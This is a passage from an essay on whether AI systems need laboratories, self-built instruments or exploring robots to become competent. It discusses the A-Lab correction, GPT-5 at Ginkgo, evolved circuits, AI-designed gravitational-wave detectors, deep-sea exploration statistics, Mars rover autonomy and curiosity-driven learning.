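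*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also argues that data can contain an answer that would take too long to extract. Its author, a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. A map of 200 cities contains the answer, but there are about 10³⁷² possible routes to compare. The example is weakened by the fact that programs that rule out most routes without trying them have found exact answers for tens of thousands of cities. Better methods can therefore overcome some limits on computing, but they can't extract an answer that the data don't contain.

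The same author thinks a system can't be superintelligent while knowing nothing about the world, because learners build new ideas out of old ones. If so, the apple is a poor model of the problem an AI system would face. A system trained on a library of physics has to find out things that aren't in the library, rather than rediscover gravity from a webcam.

### The A-Lab and its disputed compounds

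The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of target compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable or nearly so. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one, based on similar known materials, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software estimated what the product contained. If less than half of it was the target, another program chose a new recipe based on the failed attempts and on reaction energies obtained from calculations.

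According to the corrected version of the paper, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 targets. It made 30 of the 36 with recipes based on the literature, and the other six only after learning from its own failures. Published knowledge was enough to find a working recipe for about half the targets. But only 30% of the recipes worked, and the laboratory had to try them to find out which. The calculated stability was probably wrong for three of the targets it failed to make.

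The A-Lab's original paper reported 41 new compounds. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems", Chemistry World reported, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. In a preprint, Palgrave and other critics found "systematic errors all the way through", according to the magazine's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's researchers, conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray measurements better, VentureBeat reported.

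In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues later explained that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and removed a compound they had mistakenly included in the training data.

| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
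| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

For the four inconclusive compounds, the target's X-ray pattern was too similar to those of other known materials, so the measured pattern gave little evidence about which material the robots had made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which no experiment that a laboratory can run would distinguish between two explanations. The laboratory would need a different kind of measurement, possibly with an instrument it doesn't have.

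The dispute also shows that thought can be useful after an experiment. The robots had made and measured powders, but the software drew some conclusions that the measurements didn't support. Palgrave and his colleagues found problems by analysing the published work, and the later correction came from re-examining old X-ray patterns.

### GPT-5 in somebody else's laboratory

Several specialised programs chose the experiments in the A-Lab, whereas a general language model chose them in a project announced in February 2026. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's laboratory in Boston, where carts carry samples between more than 70 instruments, according to Wild (2026) in *The Autonomous Lab*. GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the working parts of cells instead of whole living cells. It chose mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results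 to form hypotheses and choose the next mixtures.

OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Once GPT-5 had access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the lowest previous cost, and it eventually cut that cost by 40%. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports that the yield per litre rose by 27%. R&D World puts the new cost at $422 per gram, which implies a previous cost of about $700. The protein was a fluorescent one that researchers use as a standard benchmark, so the saving might not apply to other proteins.

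People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the plates, according to Buntz (2026) in *The lab OS wars*. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and that two of Ginkgo's founders stressed that people need to supply the right questions and constraints. It is also unclear how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. To measure that, researchers could compare GPT-5 with a simpler search program given the same laboratory and number of tests.

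The project partly supports both Kelly and Anissimov on the pace of discovery. Testing about 6,000 mixtures per round saved a great deal of time, as Anissimov would expect. But six rounds took six months, and a faster model would not have sped up the robots or the chemistry.

GPT-5 was also looking for a better recipe, which is easier than explaining how a cell works. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, finds that such optimisation is the most common kind of experiment in automated laboratories. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, for example, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) used four software agents to design heat-tolerant enzymes, and all four quickly succeeded. The review also describes Genesis, a laboratory planned to have 1,000 tiny bioreactors. Its aim is to understand how yeast's genes work together, which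 is closer to Kelly's example of finding out how a cell ages.

### Ordinary instruments and human hands

Medra, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants general-purpose robots to do laboratory work with the instruments people already use. Its founder, Michelle Lee, told Nautilus that an ordinary centrifuge costs $2,000 and an automated one costs $80,000, although the main difference is software. By one estimate, there are 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument, and only a few hundred have automated versions. Medra therefore uses the same robots that some car factories use, and wants scientists to correct them as they would a new research assistant.

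Lee expects to switch to humanoid robots in about three years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called her plan "science fiction" because laboratory work requires dexterity that nobody knows how to reproduce. Lee conceded that robots may need five to ten years to match human hands, so models will need people to do delicate work for some time.

Xu, Wang and colleagues classify a program that chooses experiments for a person to carry out as adaptive but not embodied, and a pipetting robot that runs experiments chosen by a person as embodied but not adaptive. So one person or machine can decide what to test while another handles the materials. Even in Yudkowsky's story, where people deduce a great deal about the aliens' world, they eventually send designs to the aliens' laboratories and pay someone to mix the vials.

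But a model that relies on people to carry out its experiments may miss information. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice. She adjusts her aim according to how each skull looks and feels, and has struggled to explain to an undergraduate how she does it. A model directing her would learn whether each operation had worked, but not what she had felt. It might also lack an exact record of what she had done. If it told a researcher to heat a sample for ten minutes and they heated it for twelve, it could draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

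A robot doesn't automatically solve either problem, because many robots have no sense of touch and a robot can fail to carry out a command exactly. The model needs a good record of what happened, which it could get from sensors on a robot or on a person's tools.

Doing experiments by hand can also leave researchers less time to think about them. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said she used to rush designing experiments because she had to finish pipetting before going home. Now she spends longer on the design and the robots work overnight, according to Riddle (2026), in *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?*.

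### Does competence need experiments, or only discovery?

Kelly is right that some discoveries need new experiments, and Anissimov and Yudkowsky don't deny it. But being unable to run experiments limits what a system can know, not how competent it is. A biologist without a laboratory can't discover how cells age, but she is as competent as she would be with one.

GPT-5 learned about one kind of mixture from Ginkgo's experiments, but it could already read papers, form hypotheses and interpret data before the robots made anything. It had learned to do so without a laboratory of its own. Shetty told Riddle that Ginkgo had used the version available to everybody, and that Ginkgo had no idea whether the model would make any protein.

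An AI system could learn to judge experiments from records of failures, even if the failures weren't its own. It is reasonable to worry that a system that reads only about successes will be naive, since scientists learn to judge experiments partly by having their own go wrong, and they publish few of their failures. But the A-Lab tested about 250 recipes that didn't work, and another system could learn from the results. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can even learn how to choose interventions from recordings of an expert's choices.

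The learner also doesn't need to own the robot that runs the experiments. As with experiments on cause and effect, an accurate report is as good as running the experiment oneself, as long as the learner has good reason to trust it. For example, other people took the 1919 eclipse photographs that were used to test Einstein's theory of general relativity. Owning a robot would matter more when a result is useful only within a fraction of a second, as when a cup starts to slip, or when nobody else will run the experiment at a price the learner can pay. Those are good reasons for an AI company to buy robots, but they don't show that a system needs one to become generally competent.

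## Would an AI system need to design and build its own instruments?

Other people's robots can run experiments for an AI system, but they can measure only what their instruments detect. The argument that an AI system must build its own instruments starts from this limit. A learner whose sensors never change can combine their readings in new ways, but it cannot observe a new kind of quantity. On this view, a learner must be able to make new sensors to keep learning without limit.

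The Khepera, a small research robot, is a simple example. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes its eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each of which can report 1,024 values. Together they can report 1,024¹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, far more than any program could examine. But the robot could not tell from any of them that it was next to a magnet.

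### New words and new letters

The neuroscientist Peter Cariani made this argument in a 1993 paper, "To Evolve an Ear", and developed it in later work. Cariani (1998) considers a program that classifies things using a fixed set of features. If the designer has left out information the task requires, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem". A person has to notice this and supply better features. A device that made its own sensors would depend less on its designer's foresight, and would have what Cariani calls a degree of epistemic autonomy.

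The limit that information theory sets on learning from text applies to sensors too. If radioactive stones look and weigh the same as ordinary ones, a program with just camera and scale readings can only guess which are which.

However, some tasks that seem to need a new sensor only need a better calculation. Cariani gives the example of As and Bs that no straight line can separate on a graph of two features, but that are easy to separate once a third feature is added. Suppose the As are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the Bs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A new sensor might provide the third feature, but a program could also get it by multiplying the two readings it already has, which gives 1 for every A and −1 for every B. The program would need a new sensor if an A and a B gave identical readings.

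Cariani (1997), in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, compares recombining existing observables to making new words from the same alphabet, and creating an observable to adding a letter. By his test, an outsider who wants to keep predicting the system's behaviour has to add a variable if the system has created an observable, but not if it has only recombined existing ones.

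Cariani lists four ways a device could expand what it can observe. It could place an instrument in front of its existing sensors, as people do with a Geiger counter, which turns radiation into clicks they can hear. It could act on an object and sense the result, as a child does by poking it. It could build a new sensor, much as the immune system makes new antibodies and refines the ones that bind best. Or it could form detectors inside itself for patterns in signals it already receives. Cariani suggests that groups of neurons might produce new concepts in this last way (*Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, 2009).

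The Geiger counter is a problem for the claim that an AI system would need to design and build its own instruments, because it lets people detect radiation with ordinary ears. People now measure radioactivity and gravitational waves with senses that have barely changed since the Stone Age. A learner with fixed sensors can therefore observe new quantities, as long as something converts each one into a form those sensors can detect. The learner may not even need a new instrument. GPT-6 Astra did what Cariani calls active measurement when it moved a robot's camera, which people had supplied, to see past a tube.

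### A dish that grew an ear

The ear in Cariani's 1993 title was a device grown in the 1950s by Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes connected to a supply that limited the total current. Where the most current flowed, iron came out of the solution and formed a thread. Iron conducts better than the solution, so the thread drew more current. Because the total was limited, the threads competed for current, and those that carried none tended to dissolve.

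Pask connected some of the electrodes to output devices to see how the dish responded. When he liked the response, he increased the current, which let the threads grow but did not determine where. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect how such threads form, so any of them could change the output. If threads in one arrangement happened to respond usefully to sound, they received more current and kept growing.

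According to Bird and colleagues, Pask took about half a day to train a dish to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100. He also grew devices that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity. Nobody had designed the arrangement of threads that did the sensing.

The evidence for this is thin. Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer recalled that one night in 1956 or 1957 they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was growing an ear. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded it, and Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to rule out electrical interference, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and makes equipment hum at 100 Hz.

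Even if the device worked as Pask reported and found its own way to respond to sound, Pask had chosen sound for it to detect. People could already measure sound with ordinary instruments, such as the microphone in Beer's story.

### A circuit that turned into a radio

In a later, better documented example, Paul Layzell built a circuit board on which a computer could connect transistors in different ways by opening and closing about 1,500 switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set an oscillator's timing, but Layzell gave his board ten transistors and no capacitors.

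A genetic algorithm searched for the design. It started with random switch settings, tested each on the physical board and gave it a score. It then made new settings by combining high-scoring ones and changing them at random, and repeated the process. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

*a* + *k*(*f*min/*f*max)(*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency sampled is highest when the frequency is steady, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right. If the frequency was 60 cycles per second or less, the circuit scored only *a*, so it could not score higher by picking up mains hum. Layzell had to reward strength even when the output was just noise, because random transistor circuits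 almost never oscillate and the search would have had no partial successes to improve.

In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, apparently by amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that such a receiver needs. Each test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

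Layzell had rewarded a strong, steady output, and picking up radio waves was one way to produce it. The circuit had in a sense acquired a new observable, but it learned nothing about the computers producing the signal. People had to use an oscilloscope to work out what it was doing. The evolved radio is good evidence that trial and error with physical hardware can make use of a signal nobody had planned for, but much weaker evidence that a system becomes more competent this way.

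This knowledge, if it was knowledge at all, was also fragile. In related experiments, one kind of circuit worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected to it, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new sensor, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect it. Someone simulating Layzell's board would have had no reason to include the radio waves from other computers. The oscillators also failed in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. The argument is strong for influences nobody foresaw, but weaker when engineers know which quantity matters and can include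 it. For example, NASA engineers evolved the shape of an antenna in simulation, and it flew on small satellites in 2006.

### Detectors designed on a computer

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, splits a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm slightly while it shortens the other, which changes how the light from the two arms combines.

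In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements of the same kinds of parts. Computers search much more efficiently when they can improve a design in small steps, but adding or removing a mirror is an all-or-nothing change. The researchers therefore started from a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. Making a mirror almost fully transparent has much the same effect as removing it, so a program could turn one layout into another by gradually changing numbers such as the mirrors' transparency.

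An optical design on a five-by-five grid has up to 463 adjustable numbers, including distances, laser powers and mirror weights. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that there are roughly 10³⁰ possible configurations and that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

The search program, Urania, began with thousands of designs. A simulator calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, and Urania adjusted the numbers in whatever direction improved the result. It penalized designs whose light was strong enough to damage the optics. It spent more effort on the better designs, but added small random changes to avoid getting stuck. It also removed parts that contributed nothing. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on one processor. Krenn and colleagues suggested a simulator that would reduce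 the computation needed by calculating directly how each number affects the result. Klimesch has since presented a new tool for such searches, Differometor, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*.

The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned design for LIGO. They also adjusted Voyager's parameters to suit each target, so that any remaining improvement had to come from a new layout.

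| Target | Frequencies (cycles per second) | Largest predicted gain over adjusted Voyager | Over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars after a merger | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are the largest gains at any frequency in each range, and the average gains are smaller. Even so, a detector that is *s* times as sensitive can detect the same event *s* times as far away, so it covers *s*³ times as much space. The best design for detecting merged neutron stars is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect them about 69 times as often.

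The gains in the table don't account for thermal noise, the tiny movements that heat causes in a mirror's coating. When the researchers simplified three designs and calculated this noise, it was too high in those with very short cavities, so they searched again with a longer minimum length. The general-use design still needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Some of Urania's designs also scored well without doing what was intended, much as Layzell's circuits did. When the simulator checked too few frequencies, the program produced detectors that were sensitive at those frequencies and almost no others.

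Krenn and colleagues published all the designs that beat the adjusted Voyager (the 2023 version of the paper gives their number as both 50 and 59), but the designs remain predictions. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a Space.com report from April 2025, says only that a few could become upgrades to existing observatories after successful testing. A different design program from Krenn's group proposed a new way to entangle particles of light, and physicists at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked. People still have to supervise such programs closely, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes as "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

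In Cariani's terms, Urania only makes new words, since it rearranges mirrors, lasers and beam splitters that physicists already understand. But LIGO is also an arrangement of familiar parts, and it let physicists measure something they could not measure before. So a program that can only recombine known parts could still design an instrument for something nobody has measured, if a theory predicts how that thing would affect the parts. General relativity provided such a prediction for gravitational waves a century before LIGO detected them.

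Krenn and colleagues say that their approach needs a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. Nobody could have met the last two conditions for X-rays in 1894. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them the following year because a screen across his laboratory glowed unexpectedly. His discovery supports Bird and Layzell's view that physical things can respond to influences nobody has thought to simulate. But Röntgen didn't have to build a new sensor, and a system receiving readings from the existing one might also notice that it was behaving strangely.

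### Robots that design bodies and tools

In 2003 Bird and colleagues wrote that no robot had been able to build its own sensors and means of acting. *Metasensor* (2024) reports that programs which design a robot's body and controller together still usually choose sensors from a library that people supplied. Such programs have made more progress with the rest of the body.

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulated evolution to design the shape, motors and controller of simple crawling robots. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people fitted the motors. In 2023 a program by David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues took 26 seconds on a laptop to turn a simulated block that couldn't walk into one that could. People then built a silicone robot from the design, and it walked.

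In a 2025 study called *Robot Metabolism*, Philippe Wyder and colleagues built robots from motorised bars with magnetic ends that let them join into larger machines. One pyramid-shaped robot added another bar to itself as a walking stick, which increased its downhill speed by more than 66.5%. The robot extended its own body, but people had manufactured every bar.

Language models can also design tools. In *VLMgineer*, another 2025 study, a model that handles text and images wrote code for the shape of a tool and for the movements a robot arm should make with it. A simulator tested the designs, and the model revised the best ones over several rounds. The designs did better than existing human-made tools on a set of everyday tasks. A good score in a simulator doesn't show whether a robot could make the tool or how often a physical arm would succeed with it.

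A system that supplied its own instruments would have to decide what to measure, design a device to measure it, build the device and use it. The table shows how much of this the machines did in four of the cases.

| | Choosing the aim | Designing | Making | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pask's ear | Pask chose sound | Threads grew in response to his rewards | Threads formed in a dish he had prepared | The dish responded, and Pask read its output |
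| Evolved radio | Layzell wanted an oscillator | Genetic algorithm | A computer connected ready-made transistors | The circuit amplified radio waves, and people identified them |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Physicists chose the targets | Urania, with people simplifying three designs | Not done | Not done |
| Lipson and Pollack's robots | The researchers wanted movement | Simulated evolution | A printer made the bodies, and people fitted the motors | The robots crawled |

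Programs have come closest to working alone at the design stage. They have automated some of the construction, but people provided the materials and parts. No machine in these cases identified a kind of information it lacked and set out to get it. A language model might be better at that than a genetic algorithm, since it can read about what existing instruments can't detect. GPT-5 proposed its own hypotheses at Ginkgo's laboratory, but people gave it the aim and the instruments.

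### Hands or a workshop

If information is missing from every existing record, a learner needs a new instrument to get it, or at least a new use for an old one. The argument for sensors supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the learner has to build the instrument itself. Telescopes, seismometers and hospital scanners already turn many things humans can't sense into numbers and images, which a computer can receive as easily as a person can. When existing instruments aren't enough, an AI system could send a design to a workshop and ask for the readings. The same is true of Cariani's example, the Geiger counter, which its users seldom build themselves.

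One reason for a system to have direct control of some hardware is speed. On Layzell's board, the computer set the switches in less than a millisecond, waited five milliseconds for the circuit to settle, and sampled its output for two. At about eight milliseconds per test, it could try up to 450,000 circuits an hour, faster than any workshop could rewire them. But the computer did this through an interface card, without a robot, so even a search that depends on physical trial and error may not need a machine with arms or legs.

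General competence probably does include recognising that information is missing. This is hard because a program that keeps making mistakes may lack a measurement, but it may also have chosen the wrong calculation or be dealing with something that is partly random. Researchers could test an AI system on a mixture of such problems. In some, like the As and Bs, the answer would be in the data but hard to extract. In others, like the stones, the researchers would have removed the one measurement needed. The system could either answer or ask a laboratory for a measurement of its choice, with a penalty for each request. A competent system would multiply the two features for the As and Bs and ask for a Geiger counter for the stones. It should also be able to describe a new instrument when no existing one would do.

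A person who can't solder could pass this test, and so could a system without a robot. Such a system would have less epistemic autonomy than one with its own factory, because an outside workshop can refuse an order, misunderstand it or take months to deliver. These problems seriously hinder discovery, and most scientists face them too.

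## What would robots learn by exploring places such as the deep ocean?

An AI system can order an instrument from a workshop, but a person or machine still has to take it to the right place. In the AI Magazine article *Agents of exploration and discovery* (2021), Pat Langley called on AI researchers to build robots that would travel to remote places and make scientific sense of them. His examples include a rover on Venus, where thick cloud hides the surface from satellites, and an underwater vehicle among the hot springs of the ocean floor. Existing robot explorers mostly collect data for people to interpret. Langley wanted robots that would notice relations among their specimens and suggest what could have produced them, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace did on their voyages.

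### What an explorer has to do

To explore, a robot has to work out where it is, choose where to go next, find a safe route and keep improving its map. It finds its position by comparing its sensor readings with the readings predicted for various points on the map. A mistake about its position can cause mistakes in the map.

According to Langley, to make discoveries the robot must also sort what it finds into kinds, look for regularities, and explain them by something it can't observe directly. On the seabed, this could mean identifying several kinds of mussel, noticing that one lives only near warm vents, and proposing that bacteria inside it live off chemicals in the water.

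Langley considers both fields fairly mature, after about 50 years of work on robot exploration and 40 on programs that make discoveries. But the maps that exploring robots make mostly record what occupies each small block of space, which is much less than a scientific description. Discovery programs have usually handled one stage of the work at a time, using data already collected or supplied by a fixed laboratory.

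Combining the two raises further problems. The robot has to survive in a place nobody understands, without damaging or contaminating it. It has to pick sites that might show it something new, then decide which of the many unfamiliar things to spend its limited time on. Langley suggests it should prefer rocks it can't explain with its current models. Because a distant robot can send very little data home, it also has to condense its findings. Occasional advice from people would make several of these problems easier, and Langley thinks it could make such robots practical in the near term.

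Langley presents all this as an "audacious" goal for AI research, but he doesn't claim that general intelligence requires it. He proposes sending robots to these places because people would find it hard to survive there. In a later paper, *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, he also challenges researchers to combine eight abilities involved in discovery.

His robots would also need a lot of knowledge before they set out. He expects them to rely on established theories of chemistry, hydrology and ecology, and mostly to fill in details. On this plan, the robots would already be competent when they started exploring. He comes closest to the strong claim when he suggests that a robot should use its discoveries to explore better, for instance by learning which kinds of ground are easy to cross. The robot would learn from this, but much of what it learned might be useful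 only in that place.

He adds that the biologist Joshua Lederberg's enthusiasm for a robotic search for life on Mars was apparently a major inspiration for DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. This history doesn't support the strong claim either, because DENDRAL led to many publications in chemistry without ever needing a robot.

### How much of the seafloor people have seen

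An underwater explorer would have plenty of facts to collect. Bell, Johannes and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How little we've seen* that people have seen between 0.0006% and 0.001% of the deep seafloor, the part at least 200 metres below the surface. They gathered 43,681 records of dives since 1958 by crewed submersibles, remotely operated and autonomous vehicles, towed cameras, and landers, which sink to the bottom and stay in one spot.

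In one of their two methods, they used recorded tracks to estimate the average area each type of vehicle covered per dive, assuming that its cameras viewed a strip 10 to 20 metres wide. They then applied these averages to the dives in their collection. They merged overlapping tracks to avoid counting the same patch twice. The total was between 1,259 and 2,130 square kilometres.

The other method estimated the area seen from the time vehicles spent on the bottom. The crewed submersible Alvin, for example, spent about 23,948 hours there. At an assumed speed of 1.39 kilometres per hour, viewing a strip 10 metres wide, it would have covered about 333 square kilometres. Bell and colleagues put the average across all vehicles at 2.9 square kilometres per vehicle per year. Twenty vehicles working at that rate for 66 years would have seen about 3,800 square kilometres, or 0.0011% of the deep seafloor.

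Both figures are rough. Crewed submersibles account for about 85% of the larger, dive-based total, and the average used for all of them comes from Alvin alone. The dive-based method also leaves out autonomous vehicles, because their records often didn't show whether they had taken pictures. Navies and oil companies keep many of their records private. But even if the true area were ten times the higher estimate, it would still be about 0.01% of the deep seafloor.

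Michigan Public's *Humans still haven't seen 99.999% of the deep seafloor* (2025) points out that sonar can map the shape of the seafloor without a camera, so the unseen parts aren't completely unknown. A tiny sample can also be quite informative if it is random. If some habitat covered 1% of the seafloor, 500 looks at random places would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

The sample is biased towards a few places and shallower water. About 65% of the observations come from within 200 nautical miles of the United States, Japan or New Zealand. Nearly half of all recorded dives in underwater canyons were in Monterey Canyon, off California, while about 95% of known canyons have no recorded dives. Three-quarters of the ocean is between 2,000 and 6,000 metres deep, but only about a quarter of dives in the 2010s went below 2,000 metres.

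Even a random sample would be a poor way to find rare things. Hydrothermal vents, the hot springs in Langley's example, cover an estimated 50 square kilometres, or about one part in 6.7 million of the deep seafloor. If each of 44,000 dives had looked at one random point, the chance that any of them landed on a vent would have been less than 1%. Expeditions now find vents with sonar and chemical sensors. At the current pace, 1,000 vehicles would take more than 100,000 years to look at the whole deep seafloor once, so an explorer that chose its sites well would be very valuable.

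### What robot explorers decide for themselves

In late 2019, researchers tested a planning program called Spock inside Kolumbo, an active underwater volcano near the Greek island of Santorini. According to *Spock versus the volcano*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), Spock chose a site for WHOI's vehicle Nereid Under Ice to visit, but a human pilot drove it there. After a student gave the command, the vehicle's arm also sucked up sediment without anyone steering it. WHOI (2020) called this the first known automated sample by a robotic arm in the ocean.

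Choosing a site and moving an arm are two of the abilities an explorer needs, but people had set the expedition's aims and took the sediment away to study. WHOI's *Three ocean robots that plunge into active volcanoes* describes another WHOI robot, Mesobot, which collects traces of DNA by pumping large volumes of seawater through filters as it travels. Biologists may discover a new species from these samples without Mesobot learning anything.

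Robots on Mars need more independence because a signal from Earth can take around twenty minutes to reach them. NASA's Curiosity rover has used a program called AEGIS since 2016 to pick rocks for its laser instrument. Mission scientists describe the kind of target they want, and AEGIS finds one in the rover's pictures and measures it before anyone on Earth has seen it. Its developers reported in 2017 that it hit the desired kind of material about 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for aiming the laser blindly.

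On the newer Perseverance rover, a program called On Board Planner has scheduled activities since October 2023. The ground team used to fix the times in advance, but the planner can adjust them when a job takes more or less time than expected. This has significantly reduced the rover's idle time, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports that the planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. People still decide what the rover should investigate.

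Perseverance also does nearly all its driving without direct human control, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026). Its AutoNav software steers around obstacles but sees only from the rover's position and can't plan very far ahead, so human drivers have laid out waypoints for it to follow. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave that job to Claude, Anthropic's language model, for two drives of 210 and 246 metres.

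NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

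The human drivers made a few small changes. They divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic says that Claude had not seen those pictures, but NASA JPL describes the model as using the same imagery and data as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the correction is better evidence of what information Claude lacked than of how well it judged the route.

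Claude planned these routes across difficult ground on another planet without going there, which counts against the strong claim. Physical experience still mattered, but it came from the rover and its engineers, who supplied data and experience from years of driving it. The trial was also short, and its two drives are a tiny part of the distance Perseverance has covered. By October 2026, the rover had travelled farther than any other vehicle on another planet, according to CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in how the trial looks.

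### Rewarding a robot for being wrong

These explorers carry out aims that people gave them. Researchers have also tried to build agents that explore in order to learn, by using reinforcement learning with a reward they call curiosity. In its simplest form, the agent predicts what its sensors will show after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖².

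This sends the agent towards things it doesn't yet understand. As its predictions improve, familiar things become less rewarding and it moves on.

The method fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a room contains a cupboard door, which always opens when the robot pulls it, and a light that is on or off at random. Before the robot has learned anything, it gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its squared error is 0.25 for both. With practice, its error for the door falls to zero. Its error for the light stays at 0.25 because one half is the best possible prediction. The light is then the only source of reward, so the robot has a reason to keep watching it indefinitely.

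Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random, which greatly slowed its progress towards the exit. A robot with this reward could have the same problem in the deep ocean, where particles of dead plankton and other debris constantly drift down. It might hover in place to watch them.

One solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. The robot then gets no reward for watching the light, since it never gets better at predicting it. Another is to train several prediction programs and reward the robot for going where their predictions differ. With enough data, they should all give the light a probability of one half. Their predictions differ mainly on things they have too little data about, which are the things worth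 exploring.

Burda and colleagues also found that agents rewarded only for curiosity could make good progress in many video games. This may be partly because game designers show new scenery to players who do well and send players who die back to a familiar starting point. No one designed the seabed this way, so the most novel view there may not be the most useful one.

Russell Mendonca and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested curiosity-driven learning on a physical robot called ALAN in 2023. Mendonca said they wanted an AI "that learns by setting its own objectives", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A robot that can autonomously explore real-world environments* (2023). The researchers rewarded ALAN for changing its surroundings and for seeking changes it was unsure about. They did not count the robot's own movements, since it could otherwise have earned reward by waving its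 arm. ALAN practised in two toy kitchens and learned, after fairly few trials, to move objects into arrangements that people showed it in pictures.

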